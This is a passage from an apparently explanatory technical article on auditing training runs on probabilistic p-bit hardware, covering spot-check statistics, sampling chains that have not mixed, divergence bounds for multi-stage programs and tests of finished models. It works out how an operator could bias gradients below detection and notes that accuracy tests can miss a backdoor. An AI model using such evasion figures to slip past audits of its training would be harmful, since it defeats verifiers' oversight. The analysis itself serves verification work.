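As with false records on a GPU, if 1% of the steps are bad, 300 random checks will include at least one bad step with 95% probability (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a noisy test won't always recognise a bad step. If it recognises one with probability q, checking a randomly chosen step exposes the operator with probability 0.01q.

| Share of bad steps | Chance of recognising a bad step | Checks needed for 95% detection |
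|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 29,956 |

The last row corresponds to 12 bad steps in a run of 120,000, and 300 checks would find one of them only 3% of the time. The exact checks on every step limit the damage so few steps can do. Since every average lies between −1 and +1, a gradient can't exceed 2, so at a learning rate of 0.003 no valid update can change a weight by more than 0.006, ignoring momentum. Twelve bad steps can therefore change a weight by at most 0.072. But 1,200 bad steps, or 1% of the run, could change it by 7.2, which is enough to produce a different model.

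A verifier doesn't need a sampling chip for such an audit. Niazi and colleagues did a similar training run on an ordinary processor with a tenth of the sweeps, and 12,000 updates took 57.5 hours. At that speed, 300 updates would take about an hour and a half, and roughly 14 hours with the full number of sweeps.

An operator can also push a weight steadily in one direction by an amount that stays within the noise. Adding 0.002 to each gradient shifts it by only a tenth of a standard error, but would move the weight by 0.72 over 120,000 steps if later updates didn't correct it. Pooling 300 audited steps raises the shift to 1.7 standard errors, which is still easy to mistake for chance, and reaching four takes 1,600 steps. The verifier can reduce this to about 800 steps by drawing far more samples than the operator, but can't remove the noise in the operator's own averages.

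### When the chains have not mixed

More samples reduce the noise in a gradient but not the systematic error from runs that stop before equilibrium. In the two-p-bit model with a coupling of 3, if each sample comes from a separate run that starts with both p-bits at −1, the first p-bit averages 0.05 after 100 sweeps, compared with 0.46 at equilibrium. The gradient for its bias parameter is therefore off by about 0.42. A verifier who ran 1,000 sweeps would find a difference of more than 20 standard errors and might accuse an honest operator of cheating.

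The operator's claim must therefore state the number of sweeps, and the verifier must run the same number. The learned bias also depends on this number. If the first p-bit has an average of 0.46 in the data and the coupling stays at 3, training with 100 sweeps ends at a bias of about 0.875 instead of 0.5. The model matches the data after 100 sweeps, but the p-bit's average rises to 0.70 if the model keeps running.

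Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found the same effect in models of digits and eight other kinds of data. When they trained a model with short runs of k sweeps from random starting points, its samples were best after about k sweeps and then got worse. Mixing slowed during training, so a number of sweeps that was enough at first was later too few. The effect appeared after about 1,000 updates with 10 sweeps per update, but only after more than 100,000 updates with 10,000 sweeps per update.

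*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) measured the effect of too little sampling per update in a model small enough for exact calculation. Some patterns in the weights became too strong, and late in training the model moved further from the correct distribution. In Niazi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose considerably up to about 10,000 sweeps per update and improved little beyond that. They took that number as an estimate of the network's mixing time.

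The starting point of the free-running phase matters as much as the number of sweeps. Contrastive divergence usually starts this phase from training examples, while a variant, persistent contrastive divergence, continues from where the previous update left off. Under that variant, the operator must also commit to the configurations at the start of each step, because a verifier who starts from different ones may get different averages. Some training methods add a penalty to keep the weights from making the model mix too slowly, and the record must include that penalty too.

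### Programs made of many sampled stages

When a program passes the output of one sampled stage to the next, the KL divergences of the stages add up, as mentioned in the first section. Amico and colleagues' full bound is:

KL(final outputs) ≤ KL(whole runs) = Σ (average KL of each stage)

Each KL divergence is taken from the intended program to the one on the chip. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its stages, so the logarithm of the ratio of a run's probabilities under the two programs is a sum with one term per stage. Averaging this sum over runs of the intended program gives the equality. The inequality holds because discarding intermediate results can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

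Suppose a program simulates 20 trading days, one stage per day, and each stage has an average divergence of at most 0.001. The divergence of the whole run is then at most 0.02, and its total variation distance from the intended run is at most 0.1. The verifier can establish this by checking single stages, without testing the enormous distribution of complete runs. The measurements must be accurate, however, because the chance divergence of 0.00075 from the four-p-bit calibration test (16 configurations, 10,000 samples) would add up to 0.015 over 20 stages.

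The averages must also weight each input by its probability in the program. If the verifier tests a stage with uniformly random inputs, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio between an input's probability in the program and its probability in the test. Suppose a stage has ten input p-bits and one of the 1,024 possible inputs occurs half the time in the program. The ratio is 512, so a measured divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the stage contributes at most 0.512. To avoid this, the verifier can take inputs from recorded runs on the chip. The bound then applies with the roles of the two programs swapped, provided the verifier measures each stage's divergence in that direction as well.

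The bound gives no guarantee if even one stage goes unchecked, because that stage could replace the result completely. Random spot checks are therefore weaker evidence for a program's output than they may appear. In some programs, the stages share weights, so the verifier can test one set of weights on inputs from all the stages. Amico and colleagues' market simulator, for example, applies the same weights every day.

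The actual error is often much smaller than the sum, because later stages can shrink earlier errors. If every stage halves the distance between any two input distributions and adds an error of at most 0.01 in total variation distance, the final error stays below 0.02 no matter how many stages the program has. In other programs, errors build up. Amico and colleagues simulated a single particle moving on a 5 × 5 grid in 60 layers of random steps. Each compiled step had a small chance of creating extra particles, so the average number of particles drifted away from one.

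They then trained the stages together so that later ones could compensate for earlier errors. A stage trained this way may deviate from its original target by design, which is another reason to compare it with the distribution that its loaded weights define.

A training run is also a program of this kind, where each stage turns one set of weights into the next. For this bound to keep the final weights within a total variation distance of 0.1 of an honest run's, the average divergence over 120,000 updates would have to stay below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Shifting every gradient in the same direction by 0.0006 standard errors would reach this limit, but even pooling all 120,000 steps would raise the shift to only 0.2 standard errors, which is too small to detect reliably. Auditing steps can restrict large deviations from the declared training, but it can't certify the distribution of the final weights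 this precisely.

### Testing the finished model

A verifier can also test the trained model directly, without any record of the training run. One common measure is held-out likelihood, the probability the model assigns to data it didn't see in training. Anyone with Z1T's weights can calculate this digitally, because the model gives explicit probabilities for the next token. For a Boltzmann machine, the verifier has to estimate the partition function, which is difficult if the model mixes slowly.

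A good likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples. In Decelle and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by contrastive divergence with 10 sweeps per update reached a high likelihood but couldn't produce any recognisable digits from a random start. A model trained with 10 sweeps from random starts had a very poor likelihood but soon produced decent digits. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) warns against treating a model trained without convergence as an approximate probability distribution of the data. The verifier should test such a model with the starting point and number of sweeps that its users will use.

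A verifier can test a trained model's behaviour without computing the partition function. Decelle and colleagues mixed 1,000 generated samples with 1,000 real ones and checked whether each sample's nearest neighbour came from the same group. If the two groups are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time. For a classifier, the verifier can measure accuracy on new examples. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Such tests can miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret input.

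None of these scores shows how much computation went into the model. Niazi and colleagues' digit model had about 30,000 weights and reached the same 90% accuracy as a conventional Boltzmann machine with 3.25 million, though only the smaller model could generate recognisable digits. A tenfold increase in sampling, from 10,000 to 100,000 sweeps per update, barely changed the accuracy. Extropic's extrapolation suggests that Z1T needs about ten times as many training operations as OpenAI's older language model GPT-2 to reach the same loss on held-out text.

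A finished model's samples can sometimes indicate how many sweeps per update its training used. If an operator claims to have used 10,000 sweeps per update from random starts, but the model's samples are best after 10 sweeps and then get worse, Decelle and colleagues' results suggest that the claim is false. This check doesn't work if the sampling runs during training were long enough to mix, and it doesn't show how many updates the operator made.
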